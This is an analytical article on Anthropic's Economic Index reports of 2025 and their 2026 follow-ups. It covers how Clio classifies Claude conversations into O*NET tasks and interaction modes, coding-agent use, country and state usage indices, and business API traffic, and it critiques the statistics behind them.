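# Anthropic's Economic Index after its first report: the 2025 follow-ups and how their methods changed

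## What the Economic Index is and how it sorts conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and open datasets on how people and businesses use Claude, the AI model of the US company Anthropic. The first report came out in February 2025. Three more followed that year: one on a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March), one on software development (April) and one on where Claude is used and how businesses use it (September). Anthropic published three more in 2026. All the reports use the same basic method, in which Claude reads a large sample of conversations and sorts each one by the kind of work in it, and Anthropic's researchers study the totals.

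In the March report, Anthropic (2025) said the Index's aim was to understand AI's effects on labour markets and the economy over time. By 2026 Anthropic had become more ambitious, and in the agenda of its in-house Anthropic Institute it promised more detailed and more frequent Index data as an early warning of disruption.

Economists already studied AI's effects on work by forecasting which tasks it could do, running experiments on productivity and surveying workers. In the first Index report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) argued that none of these methods can follow how real use changes as models improve, and that surveys capture only what people report about themselves. Researchers can also check forecasts against usage records. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues predicted in 2023 that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks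 of 80% of US workers. Handa and colleagues found AI use in at least a tenth of the tasks of about 57% of occupations. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of workers and the second is a share of occupations.

Handa and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that their approach captures use as it occurs in the workplace. Anthropic cannot see what job a user holds or what the user does with an answer, whereas survey researchers can at least ask. When Handa and colleagues checked conversations that had passed a filter for occupational relevance, 23% had nothing to do with work and 5–10% were coursework.

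### One conversation from start to finish

In an invented example, a florist who sells online has a short Python script that adds up the week's orders, and it stops with an error. She pastes the script and the error message into Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, and asks for a fix. The fix produces a different error, so she pastes that in too, and the second fix works.

To enter the February 2025 report, her conversation would first have to land in a sample of one million from the Free and Pro plans, drawn from one week in December 2024. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then answers yes or no to a screening question: does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task? Hers does. (Anthropic dropped this filter in the March report.)

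Claude then matches each conversation to a task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations as lists of tasks. Its 19,530 task statements are too many to show Claude at once, so the researchers arranged them in a tree, under 12 broad headings divided into 474 narrower ones. Claude picks the best broad heading, then the best narrower heading under it, then the best task under that. It might match the florist's conversation to the task of modifying existing software to correct errors. Each conversation gets one task, but Handa and colleagues found similar results when they allowed up to three.

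O\*NET links the task to one or more occupations, here perhaps software developers, and each occupation belongs to an occupational group, here "Computer and Mathematical". If several occupations share a task, the count is split equally among them. The florist's conversation therefore counts as software work, because the Index describes tasks and does not directly show who performs them.

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand. They accepted Claude's choice in 95.3% of cases at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of single tasks. With so few cases, chance could move the last figure by five or six points. The conversations came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, because the company's privacy policy let researchers read those conversations. Such users may not be typical.

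In a second, more informative test, the researchers grouped about 2.8 million conversations by topic, matched whole groups to O\*NET instead of single conversations, and compared the results with those of the original method. The correlation between the two was at least 0.95 for occupational groups, 0.70 for occupations, and 0.47 for single tasks. Many O\*NET tasks overlap, so two sensible methods can easily produce different matches. Findings about occupational groups are therefore more reliable than findings about any one task.

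### The five interaction modes

Anthropic separately asks Claude how the user and the model worked together. The Index groups the five possible answers into two categories, automation and augmentation. The examples below follow those of Handa and colleagues.

| Mode | Heading | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth | A user asks Claude to format a technical document |
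| Feedback loop | Automation | Claude does the task while the user returns errors or results | A user pastes in one Python error after another |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude refine a piece of work together | A user asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user wants an explanation | A user asks how neural networks work |
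| Validation | Augmentation | Claude checks the user's own work | A user asks whether the logic of a database query is right |

Claude chooses the mode that appears most often in the conversation. It may also answer "None", and its instructions encourage it to do so liberally. The published February shares for automation and augmentation add up to 100%, so they presumably exclude conversations labeled "None". In another hand check of 150 conversations, raters agreed with 90.7% of Claude's labels.

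The florist's conversation is a feedback loop and so counts as automation. She took part at every step, but only by passing on the computer's error messages. A pupil who asks for the solution to a geometry problem also counts as automation, though nobody's job is at stake. Someone who rewrites a finished draft outside the chat window appears to have delegated the whole task, so Handa and colleagues thought the true share of augmentation might be higher. The definition of a feedback loop also changed slightly in September, when *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) described it as automating a task and giving Claude feedback as needed. This is looser than the February definition and closer to task iteration.

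### How Clio works

The Economic Index sorts conversations with a system called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) presented the system as a way for an AI company to learn from millions of conversations without having staff read them. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Clio first extracts facets, which are features of a conversation such as its language, its number of turns or what the user wants. A simple program can count turns, but for most other facets Claude reads the conversation and answers a question about it. The answer leaves out names and other identifying details, and is at most two sentences long if the question is open-ended. The O\*NET task and the interaction mode are also facets, but their answers come from a fixed list, so Clio only has to count the answers.

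Open-ended answers are harder to group because people can describe the same request in many ways. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then divides the answers into a chosen number of clusters, putting each answer in the cluster whose centre is nearest. To name a cluster, Claude reads 50 answers from inside it and 50 from just outside, so that the name fits that cluster and not its neighbours.

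A large run yields thousands of clusters, which Clio arranges in a hierarchy. It splits them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader headings for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate headings, assigns every cluster to the heading that fits best and renames the headings to match their contents. The process repeats until only a few headings remain. Each level's target size is a constant fraction of the size of the level below it. With *n*<sub>base</sub> entries at the bottom, *n*<sub>top</sub> at the top and *L* levels, that fraction is (*n*<sub>top</sub>/*n*<sub>base</sub>)<sup>1/(*L*−1)</sup>.

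Handa and colleagues built the O\*NET tree with the same procedure, using task statements in place of clusters. For 19,530 tasks, 12 top headings and three levels, the formula gives about 484 middle-level headings, close to the actual 474. Clio can also build a hierarchy from conversations without O\*NET, and it produced the 630-category bottom-up taxonomy of March 2025 this way.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Raters also checked Claude's summaries of randomly chosen real conversations and found 93% accurate. The main weakness was that Claude sometimes left out part of the user's request when summarizing long conversations on several topics.

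### What leaves the system

Researchers who use Clio for the Index see totals and cluster descriptions, never the conversations. Clio protects private information in four steps. Claude leaves private details out of its summaries of conversations, Clio discards small clusters, Claude leaves private details out of the cluster descriptions, and a final check removes any description that still contains some. In a trial on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, in about 1.5% of the summaries and in none of the cluster descriptions.

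Those results are measurements and carry no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues explained that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free text. A later study, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), examines attacks designed to extract private information from Clio's output. In its safety investigations, Anthropic omits the size limits and the final check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

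Appel and colleagues set out minimum sizes for the Index's data in September 2025. A cell, such as one task in one country, needs at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts to stay in the data. Clusters of user requests need at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. These minimums matter more now that the Index covers places. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues had listed the lack of support for geographic analysis as one of Clio's protections.

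The February report counted a task as having AI use only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least 5 accounts in a sample of a million. With a larger sample, more tasks would meet these limits even if people used Claude in the same way.

### The February 2025 baseline

Later comparisons start from the figures of Handa and colleagues, who found that computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 37.2% of use and arts, design and media for 10.3%. Augmentation made up 57% of use and automation 43%. Appel and colleagues later put the directive mode alone at 27%.

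About 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and only about 4% had it in at least three quarters. Physical therapists were at the one-quarter mark, with AI used for research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment. Handa and colleagues concluded that people were using AI for particular tasks within occupations, and that use across most of an occupation's tasks was still rare.

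### From Societal Impacts to the economists

The Index began in Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which Anthropic describes as a technical research team that explores real-world use of AI. Alex Tamkin proposed Clio, led the project and built the first version with Deep Ganguli. Miles McCain built the version that could handle large volumes. For the February report, Tamkin proposed the idea and led the design of the methods, Kunal Handa led the experiments, and McCain built the infrastructure. The March report has no named authors and ends with job advertisements for Societal Impacts researchers and an economist.

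Ruth Appel, Peter McCrory and Tamkin led the September report, with McCain, Tyler Neylon and Michael Stern. Tamkin, McCain and Stern had worked on Clio, and the other three were new. Handa, Ganguli, Saffron Huang and Esin Durmus, who were all authors in February, now appeared in the acknowledgements. The change in authorship therefore seems to have begun between March and September 2025, though people who had built the method remained authors.

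Ekpotu (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*, dates the announcement of the Anthropic Institute to March 11, 2026. Anthropic listed Societal Impacts and Economic Research as separate teams within the institute. In May, Anthropic called the Index the Economic Research team's flagship on the team's page, *Economic Research*. By November the team was called Economics, and Anthropic presented the Index as part of its mission.

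The labels on the reports' web pages are weaker evidence, since Anthropic can change them at any time. In June 2026, the March 2025 report was labeled with both team names, and Anthropic's companion post to the September 2025 report was labeled with only Economic Research.

### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Societal Impacts kept working with Clio under a new name. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, which describes a pilot with "Anthropic Insights (formerly named 'Clio')". Three outside groups took part: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude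 Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The groups were free to publish results that Anthropic might dislike, but Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes limits on their independence. The company chose partners it already knew, paid for the runs and reviewed every cluster before release. It altered or withheld between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. The Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to share. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users in the data and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

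The early results depend heavily on the question asked. The Stanford group found that people set the direction, with Claude assisting, in nearly three quarters of conversations. Appel and colleagues, using the Index's five modes, had found a nearly even split between automation and augmentation on Claude.ai in August 2025. The samples come from different months, but the two groups also asked different questions. A person can set the direction of a task and still hand all of it to Claude.

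Anthropic also warned its partners that when a question demands an answer, Claude will find one for every conversation, even if the evidence is thin, and that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. It recommended fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and the Index uses them for tasks and modes. In Oxford's case, Anthropic removed the results of one question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

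## The March and April 2025 reports: a new chat model and a coding agent

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and made it the default model on Claude.ai. For the March report, Anthropic repeated its February analysis on one million Free and Pro conversations from the 11 days after the launch, the vast majority of which used the new model. The report therefore compares use before and after the change of model, but only over two short periods about two months apart.

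The share of computer and mathematical tasks rose from 37.2% to roughly 40%, and the shares of education and science rose modestly. Anthropic had expected more coding because the model scored better on coding benchmarks. It suggested that the other increases might have come from AI still spreading through the economy, people finding uses for code in those fields, or unexpected improvements in the model. Differences in sampling and method may also explain the increases. People who try a new model in its first days may be keener on code than the average user, students' use may vary with the school calendar, and Anthropic had changed its filter and its classifier between the two samples.

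Augmentation stayed at 57% of use, but its makeup changed. Learning conversations rose from about 23% to about 28% of all use, so task iteration and validation together must have fallen by about five points. People were asking for more explanations and doing less joint work on a text or a program.

Anthropic also published the split between automation and augmentation by type of work. Automation did not account for a majority of use in any occupational group. Augmentation reached nearly 75% in community and social service tasks, which include guidance counselling, and was closer to 50% in computing and production. Individual occupations varied more. Task iteration, in which users asked for one revision after another, made up about 58% of use for copywriters' tasks. Translators' tasks had among the highest shares of directive use, because people mostly handed over a document and took the result.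 Some people translate for themselves and ask Claude to check their work. In the February data, Handa and colleagues had found that nearly all validation conversations were about translation.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an "extended thinking" mode that users could switch on to give the model more time for hard questions. They switched it on in almost 10% of use for the tasks of computer and information research scientists, about 8% for software developers, 7% for multimedia artists and 6% for video game designers. These figures don't measure whether the extra time improved the answers.

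### Why Anthropic added 630 categories of its own

All these occupational figures depend on O\*NET, and Handa and colleagues had already listed its weaknesses. The database is static, so it cannot include new tasks that AI creates. It describes American jobs, but people use Claude in many countries. The March report gives an example of a poor fit, in which Claude matched some conversations to "fine artists, including painters, sculptors, and illustrators", though the users were probably making digital art.

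Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Where can AI be used?* that many O\*NET tasks are compound, and that it is often hard to tell which part applies in a given case. They broke the tasks into 15,989 "atomic activities", each with a verb and an object, such as "select method". The Index doesn't divide tasks this way, so if people use Claude for one part of a compound task, the whole task counts as having AI use. This can make AI's reach into an occupation look deeper than it is.

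Anthropic therefore added the bottom-up taxonomy of 630 categories, drawn from the same March conversations and arranged in three levels. Some resemble jobs, such as help with water management systems and infrastructure projects. Others, such as household plumbing problems, choosing and installing fonts, or handling time zones in code and databases, would be hard to find in a list of occupations. Each category has a description, a share of use and a split between automation and augmentation. *EconomicIndex* (2025), Anthropic's public dataset, includes these categories alongside the O\*NET results so outside researchers can compare the two, though Anthropic left the detailed analysis for later.

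Unlike O\*NET tasks, the new categories, such as one about fonts, aren't linked to occupations, so researchers can't connect them to wage and employment figures. Clio's clusters also differ from run to run, so researchers can't follow a category from one report to the next as they can an O\*NET task.

### April 2025: chat and Claude Code compared

The April report adds Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic introduced in February 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. The model sends a request to read a file, change code or run a test, and a program carries it out. The model then reads the result and continues until it marks the task complete. In a chat window, the user has to copy code and error messages back and forth.

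Anthropic analysed 500,000 interactions from 6 to 13 April 2025. Half of the initial sample came from Claude Code and half from Free and Pro conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic then removed the Claude.ai conversations that did not involve coding and reweighted the rest so that both products counted equally. The report's combined figures therefore do not represent all coding with Claude.

| Share of coding interactions | Claude Code | Claude.ai |
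|---|---|---|
| Directive | 43.8% | 27.5% |
| Feedback loop | 35.8% | 21.3% |
| Automation (both together) | 79% | 49% |
| Augmentation | 21% | 51% |

Anthropic suggested that people will automate more of their tasks as agents become common. Claude Code's 79% automation share is close to the 77% that Appel and colleagues later found in business API traffic. But developers may also open Claude Code when they want to hand over a whole task and the chat when they want an explanation. Some of the 30-point gap probably comes from this choice of tool rather than from the agent changing how people work.

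### Does a feedback loop count as automation?

Anthropic doubted whether the feedback loop should count as automation, because a person still has to supervise and provide input, even if only by pasting an error message. It expected to need a broader framework for agents.

If feedback loops counted as augmentation instead of automation, automation would fall to 43.8% on Claude Code and 27.5% on Claude.ai. The gap between the products would shrink from 30 points to 16, and most use of Claude Code would be augmentation. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), a paper on which work skills AI can perform, counts feedback loops as augmentation and reports an augmentation rate of 78.7% from Index data. It cites this rate to support training staff to work with AI instead of cutting jobs. The same kind of data would support that advice much less strongly under Anthropic's labels.

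Agents also make the feedback loop label harder to apply. Anthropic defined a feedback loop as task completion "guided by environmental feedback", and Claude Code can get such feedback without a person supplying it. If the florist in the earlier example had used it, the agent could have run her script, hit the second error and fixed it while she did something else. Claude might label that session directive, because she gave a single instruction, or a feedback loop, because error messages guided the work. Anthropic did not explain how its classifier treated such cases.

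Coding appears more automated than other work only because Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation. In an appendix, Anthropic compared software conversations on Claude.ai with the rest. Feedback loops were 18.3 percentage points more common in software, while directive use, in which people hand over whole tasks, was 11.2 points less common, so software came out about seven points more automated. Together with the Claude.ai figures in the table, these differences imply that feedback loops made up only about 3% of non-software conversations and directive use about 39%.

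### What people built, and for whom

Much of the coding was web development. JavaScript and TypeScript, the main languages for interactive web pages, made up 31% of queries in Anthropic's sample, and HTML and CSS, which set a page's structure and appearance, made up another 28%. Python made up 14%. Anthropic speculated that people who build simple apps and interfaces might face disruption earlier than other developers. The evidence for this is thin, because about half of the interactions involved students, academics, personal projects or tutorials, and many of those users would never have hired a developer.

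Anthropic also concluded that startups were the main early adopters of Claude Code and that enterprises, meaning large established companies, lagged behind. But the report gives conflicting figures for enterprise work. Its summary puts startup work at 33% of Claude Code conversations and enterprise work at only 13%, while the body gives 32.9% and 23.8%. The body's enterprise figure is more reliable, because the report compares it with a 25.9% share on Claude.ai and calls the difference slight. The 13% may be the startup share on Claude.ai, used by mistake. Startup work was nearly 20 percentage points less common there than on Claude Code, which would put it at about 13%.

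With the figures in the report's body, startups lead enterprises by nine points instead of 20, and enterprise work is almost as common on Claude Code as in the chat. Even these figures are rough. Claude had to infer the type of project from the conversation, and it labelled only 2% of Claude Code conversations "Could Not Classify", though code rarely reveals the size of the company that owns it. Anthropic left out its Team and Enterprise plans, and so undercounted enterprise work on Claude.ai. It also left out Claude Code sessions that ran through other companies' cloud services, which large firms may prefer. Anthropic's conclusion has some support, however, because large firms presumably employ far more developers than startups do, so a startup share of a third of conversations would mean very heavy use per startup developer.

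Any lag may also have been brief. Anthropic did not open Claude Code to the general public until May 2025, a month after the sample. In its February 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic reported that enterprise use brought in more than half of Claude Code's revenue. Enterprises had clearly become major users by then, though their share of conversations may have been smaller than their share of revenue if they paid more per conversation.

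Robbes and colleagues provide a check independent of Anthropic's data. They searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for files and settings associated with any coding agent. By February 2026 they had found them in 12.08% of all projects and in 17.21% of those belonging to 20 top organisations. Much of the difference comes from Microsoft, which sells its own coding agent, and the rate for the other 19 is about 13%. The rate varied more with a project's age, from 26.37% among the youngest tenth of projects to 7.96% among the oldest. Larger and more established projects that had adopted agents also tended to use them for a smaller share of their changes. Startups may have led in 2025 partly because they had more new code to write. However, the GitHub data cover public projects, and many of the 20 organisations are technology companies, so the findings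 are poor evidence about banks or hospitals.

### Who makes the decisions: the June 2026 study

In April 2025 Anthropic asked whether people would stay involved as agents improved. The five modes are too coarse to answer this, because each session gets only one label. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) introduces a finer measure and applies it to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026.

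Claude lists the meaningful decisions in a session and sorts them into planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. It then attributes each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. So a session that the Index counts as automation can still follow a person's plan.

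How much Claude did between instructions varied with who made the decisions. A typical prompt led to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. This fell to about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Over the seven months, sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total. Deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing documents and analysing data together rose from about 10% to 20%. Better models may have left fewer errors for people to bring back, but the share of fixing would also have fallen if many more people had come for documents and data analysis. The figures also don't show what happened to feedback loops, since a session that builds something new can contain many rounds of errors.

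Anthropic also had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating measures knowledge of the subject rather than programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python can be rated an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script must enforce. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and found firm evidence, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. After adjustments for the type, value and subject of the task, the month and whether the user worked in software, novice sessions met this standard 15% of the time and sessions rated intermediate or higher did so 28–33% of the time, with little improvement beyond the intermediate level. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without having produced any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for other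 users.

A user's profession made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Claude also had to infer these occupations, and could do so in only about 70% of sessions.

The expertise result may be partly circular, because Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that goes smoothly may make its user look more expert. Anthropic adjusted for differences between tasks, but this doesn't fix the problem. The company also excluded sessions that ran without a person, such as those inside automated pipelines, which it described as a substantial share of activity. People's role across all Claude Code use is therefore probably smaller than the 70% and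 20% figures indicate.

Developers outside Anthropic have described a similar division of labour. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) studied the 2025 writings of four prominent early users of coding agents. All four made architecture and technology decisions themselves but let agents draft specifications and suggest alternatives. When the researchers surveyed a broader group of developers in 2026, people were still accountable for the result, but agents had a much larger part in the work. The study was exploratory and cannot measure the rate of that shift.

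## The September 2025 report: use by place and by business

The March and April reports treated Claude's users as one worldwide group and left out the software that businesses build on Claude. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues compared Claude use across more than 150 countries and all US states, and analyzed traffic through Anthropic's first-party API. Their report also has a chapter on how chat use had changed since the first report.

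### Measuring use by place

The geographic figures come from a million Free and Pro conversations from 4 to 11 August 2025. The researchers located each conversation by its IP address, which identifies an internet connection. They excluded VPNs and hosting services, which can hide where a user is. To compare places of different sizes, they introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI):

AUI = place's share of Claude use ÷ place's share of the working-age population (ages 15 to 64)

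The US had 21.6% of use and about 5.97% of the working-age population, so its AUI was 21.6 ÷ 5.97, or 3.62. An AUI of 1 means use is in proportion to working-age population.

| Country | Share of Claude use | AUI |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1.1% | 7.00 |
| Singapore | 0.6% | 4.57 |
| United States | 21.6% | 3.62 |
| India | 7.2% | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.7% | 0.20 |

India came second in total use but ranked far lower in use per person. Judging by the ratio of the two countries' AUIs, use per person was about 13 times as high in the US as in India.

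India's two figures also imply that it has about 27% of the working-age population, but it has less than a fifth of the world's working-age people. The calculation therefore seems to leave out China and other countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. If so, an AUI of 1 is the average for the countries included, not for the world. Despite its name, the AUI covers only Claude, so a country whose people prefer another company's chatbot will have a low AUI however much they use AI.

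Among countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample, income explained 71% of the variation in Claude use per person. On average, 1% more GDP per working-age person went with about 0.7% more use per person, so a country twice as rich as another would typically have about 1.6 times the use per person. Appel and colleagues suggested several reasons, some of them tied to income: better internet access, more office work, regulation, awareness of Claude and trust in AI. Their data can't separate the effects of these factors.

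For US states, the AUI compares each state with the country as a whole. Washington, DC led with 3.82, followed by Utah with 3.78 and California with 2.13. DC's figure may be too high, because people who commute from Maryland or Virginia can add to its use without adding to its population. The researchers found that a notable fraction of Utah's use was possibly linked to coordinated abuse, and that directive use was much more common there than average. After further checks, they believed this activity was not driving the results, but they did not report an AUI for Utah that excluded it. They also thought an unusual number of basic arithmetic requests from California might be abuse or tests of the model.

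Across states, 1% higher GDP per person was associated with 1.8% more use. This relationship was steeper than the one between countries, but income explained less than half of the variation among states. The January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* identifies a better predictor, the share of a state's workers in computer and mathematical occupations, which alone explained nearly two thirds of the variation.

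### Do people in high-use countries use Claude differently?

Appel and colleagues reported that use was more diverse in leading countries, while users elsewhere concentrated on coding. India fits this pattern: coding made up over half of its use, compared with about a third worldwide. But across all the countries they compared, the relation is too weak to support the claim. Each additional AUI point was associated with only 0.7 percentage points less computer and mathematical use, and the AUI explained less than 1% of the variation. If there were no relation, a slope at least this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.385).

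The researchers called the pattern noisy in the body of the report but left that warning out of their summary of findings. Of the four occupational groups they plotted, only office and administrative work had a statistically significant relation with the AUI, and its share rose by about 0.4 percentage points per AUI point. The researchers weighted every country equally in their regression, so a country with 200 conversations counted as much as the US with 208,000.

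The January report has firmer evidence that people's reasons for using Claude vary with national income. Claude sorted conversations from November 2025 by purpose, and coursework was more common in poorer countries, while work and personal use were more common in richer ones. This finding is narrower than the claim that people's tasks become more diverse.

A second main finding, that people automate less in countries with more use per person, holds up better. Countries differ in the tasks people bring to Claude, and some tasks are better suited to automation than others, so Appel and colleagues had to adjust for task mix. In a hypothetical country, 60% of conversations are about debugging and 40% about tutoring. If people worldwide automate 50% of debugging conversations and 30% of tutoring ones, the country's expected automation share is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%.

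The researchers calculated this expected share for every country from its real mix of O\*NET tasks, then used it to predict the country's actual automation share and its AUI. They compared the errors in the two predictions, called residuals, which are the parts of automation and use that task mix doesn't explain. Countries with more use than their task mix predicted tended to have less automation than predicted, by about 3.1 percentage points for each AUI point. The relation explained 39% of the remaining variation, and one this strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone (p < 0.001).

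In a companion post, Anthropic summarized this by saying that a 1% increase in use is associated with roughly a 3% reduction in automation. That greatly overstates the effect, because the slope applies to a whole AUI point, and going from an AUI of 1 to 2 means doubling use per person.

The adjustment also can't account for differences within a single O\*NET task. Debugging can mean correcting one line or reworking a whole program, and people in different countries may use Claude for different versions of the same task.

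Appel and colleagues speculated that early adopters might prefer automation, and that they make up a larger share of users where Claude is still rare. Evidence in the March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* counts against this, because people who had signed up at least six months earlier used the directive mode less than newer users and refined work with Claude more. The country pattern appeared again in the November 2025 data but still has no good explanation.

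### Are the gaps closing?

Between August and November 2025, use became more even across US states. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every state has the same use per person, fell from 0.37 to 0.32. The January report estimates that states could reach equal use in two to five years. Economically important technologies of the 20th century took about 50 years to spread across the country.

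The estimate assumes that every state moves towards an AUI of 1 at a steady rate:

AUI<sub>now</sub> = (AUI<sub>three months ago</sub>)<sup>β</sup>

A β of 1 would mean no convergence, and a smaller β means faster convergence. The simplest estimate was about 0.77, which means a state with an AUI of 2 would fall to about 1.7 in three months. States never become exactly equal in this model, but at that rate they would close 90% of the gap, measured in logarithms, in a little over two years.

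Random error can make convergence look faster than it is. A state that happens to have too few conversations in one sample will probably have more in the next, and so seem to catch up. Utah's suspect traffic could have a similar effect if it stopped after August, because the fall would look like convergence. Anthropic therefore made a second estimate, predicting each state's August use from the occupations of its workers, which sampling error does not affect. This gave a β of 0.86 or 0.89, depending on whether larger states counted for more, and a period of four to five years. Only the 0.89 estimate differed from 1 at even the lenient 10% level of significance, so the data are compatible with much slower convergence.

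With data from February 2026, the estimate rose to five to nine years. States were still converging, but more slowly. The five states with the most use per person had 24% of population-adjusted use, down from 30% in August 2025. If use per person were equal across states, any five would have about 10%.

The January report found no clear change in the gaps in use between countries. The March report found slightly more inequality, with the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use rising from 45% to 48%. Part of that rise may be temporary, because the sample week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users and were presumably seen mostly by Americans.

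### What businesses send through the API

A company can use the first-party API to build Claude into its own software, for example to sort incoming emails or draft replies to customers. The company pays by the token, a short piece of text, instead of paying a monthly fee. Appel and colleagues randomly sampled a million records from August 2025 from customers who made up about half of first-party API use. Each record was one prompt and Claude's response.

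Computer and mathematical tasks made up 44% of these records, compared with 36% of Claude.ai conversations. Office and administrative tasks came second at about 10%. Education made up about 4%, down from 12% on Claude.ai. The non-coding work included producing marketing material (4.7%) and processing business and recruitment data (1.9%).

Automation accounted for 77% of the records and augmentation for 12%, while on Claude.ai the two were nearly equal. Some of this difference is real, since a program that sends thousands of invoices to Claude doesn't discuss each one. But some comes from the unit of measurement, a single prompt and response, which leaves little room for a user and Claude to refine something together. If a company's employees revise a contract with Claude over ten turns, the sample can contain one of those turns as a separate record, and Claude may label it directive. The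 January report confirms that Anthropic had no data linking API requests to earlier exchanges.

### Context and cost

Appel and colleagues also asked why businesses use Claude for some tasks more than others. For each O\*NET task, they compared the average length of the input, including any attached files and instructions, with the average length of Claude's output. Across tasks, 1% more input went with 0.38% more output, which economists call an elasticity of 0.38. On the fitted line, a task with twice the input has about 1.3 times the output.

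The researchers argued from this that access to information may limit businesses more than Claude's abilities do. Their argument has three steps:

1. Tasks with longer outputs tend to be more complex.
2. Customers pay for every token, so they send only the context Claude needs.
3. Complex tasks therefore need disproportionately more context, and a firm that can't gather it will struggle to use Claude for them.

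A software company, for example, usually keeps its code in one place where Claude can read it, but a sales strategy for an important client may depend on things only the account managers know.

The example is plausible, but the elasticity is weak evidence that missing context holds firms back. Output length is a poor measure of complexity for some work, since a lawyer may need a one-word answer about a 200-page contract. More importantly, the sample contains only tasks that customers sent to Claude. To show that missing context is the obstacle, researchers would need to study firms that tried a task and gave up, or never tried it.

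Across occupational groups, tasks that cost more were also more common. Computer and mathematical tasks, for example, cost over 50% more than sales tasks and appeared far more often. The likely reason is that coding is valuable to businesses and also uses many tokens. High cost often accompanies work that Claude does well, but doesn't itself attract customers.

To reduce this problem, Appel and colleagues compared tasks within the same occupational group and adjusted for how people interacted with Claude on the same tasks in Claude.ai. After these adjustments, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use. Cost explained only 2.5% of the remaining variation in use (partial R² = 0.025), so other differences between tasks matter much more for which ones are common.

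That doesn't show that businesses are indifferent to price, though the researchers came close to suggesting it when they called the role of cost "immaterial". In an analysis they described as preliminary, they compared tasks that need different numbers of tokens, and did not observe what customers do when Anthropic changes its prices. Customers' choice of model in February 2026 suggests that they weigh cost against value. According to the March report, API customers' use of Opus, Anthropic's more expensive class of model, rose by 2.8 percentage points for each additional $10 in the hourly wage attached to a task, compared with 1.5 points among Claude.ai users.

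### Does the API represent enterprise use?

Anthropic calls the API sample "enterprise data", but it omits much enterprise use and includes other kinds of use. It excludes employees who use Claude through their company's Team or Enterprise chat plan and, as Anthropic noted in 2026, companies that reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud Vertex. It can include small developers and consumer apps whose users never deal with Anthropic. In November 2025, Claude classified only 74% of API records as work. Heavy API use also need not come from large firms, since Anthropic concluded in April 2025 that startups were ahead of them in adopting Claude Code.

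Comparisons over time are even harder because the traffic changed. By February 2026, Claude Code made up a large share of the API sample. It splits a coding job into many small requests, and the Index labels each request as a separate task. A developer who asks for one new feature may therefore add dozens of records.

This affects later figures for how concentrated use was in a few tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 28% of API records in August 2025, 32% in November and 33% in February 2026. The February figure might have been higher without Claude Code, whose small requests spread coding over many task categories. Computer and mathematical tasks rose to 46% in November, although another chapter of the January report puts them at 52%. Office and administrative tasks rose to 13%, which Anthropic linked to the automation of email, document processing and scheduling.

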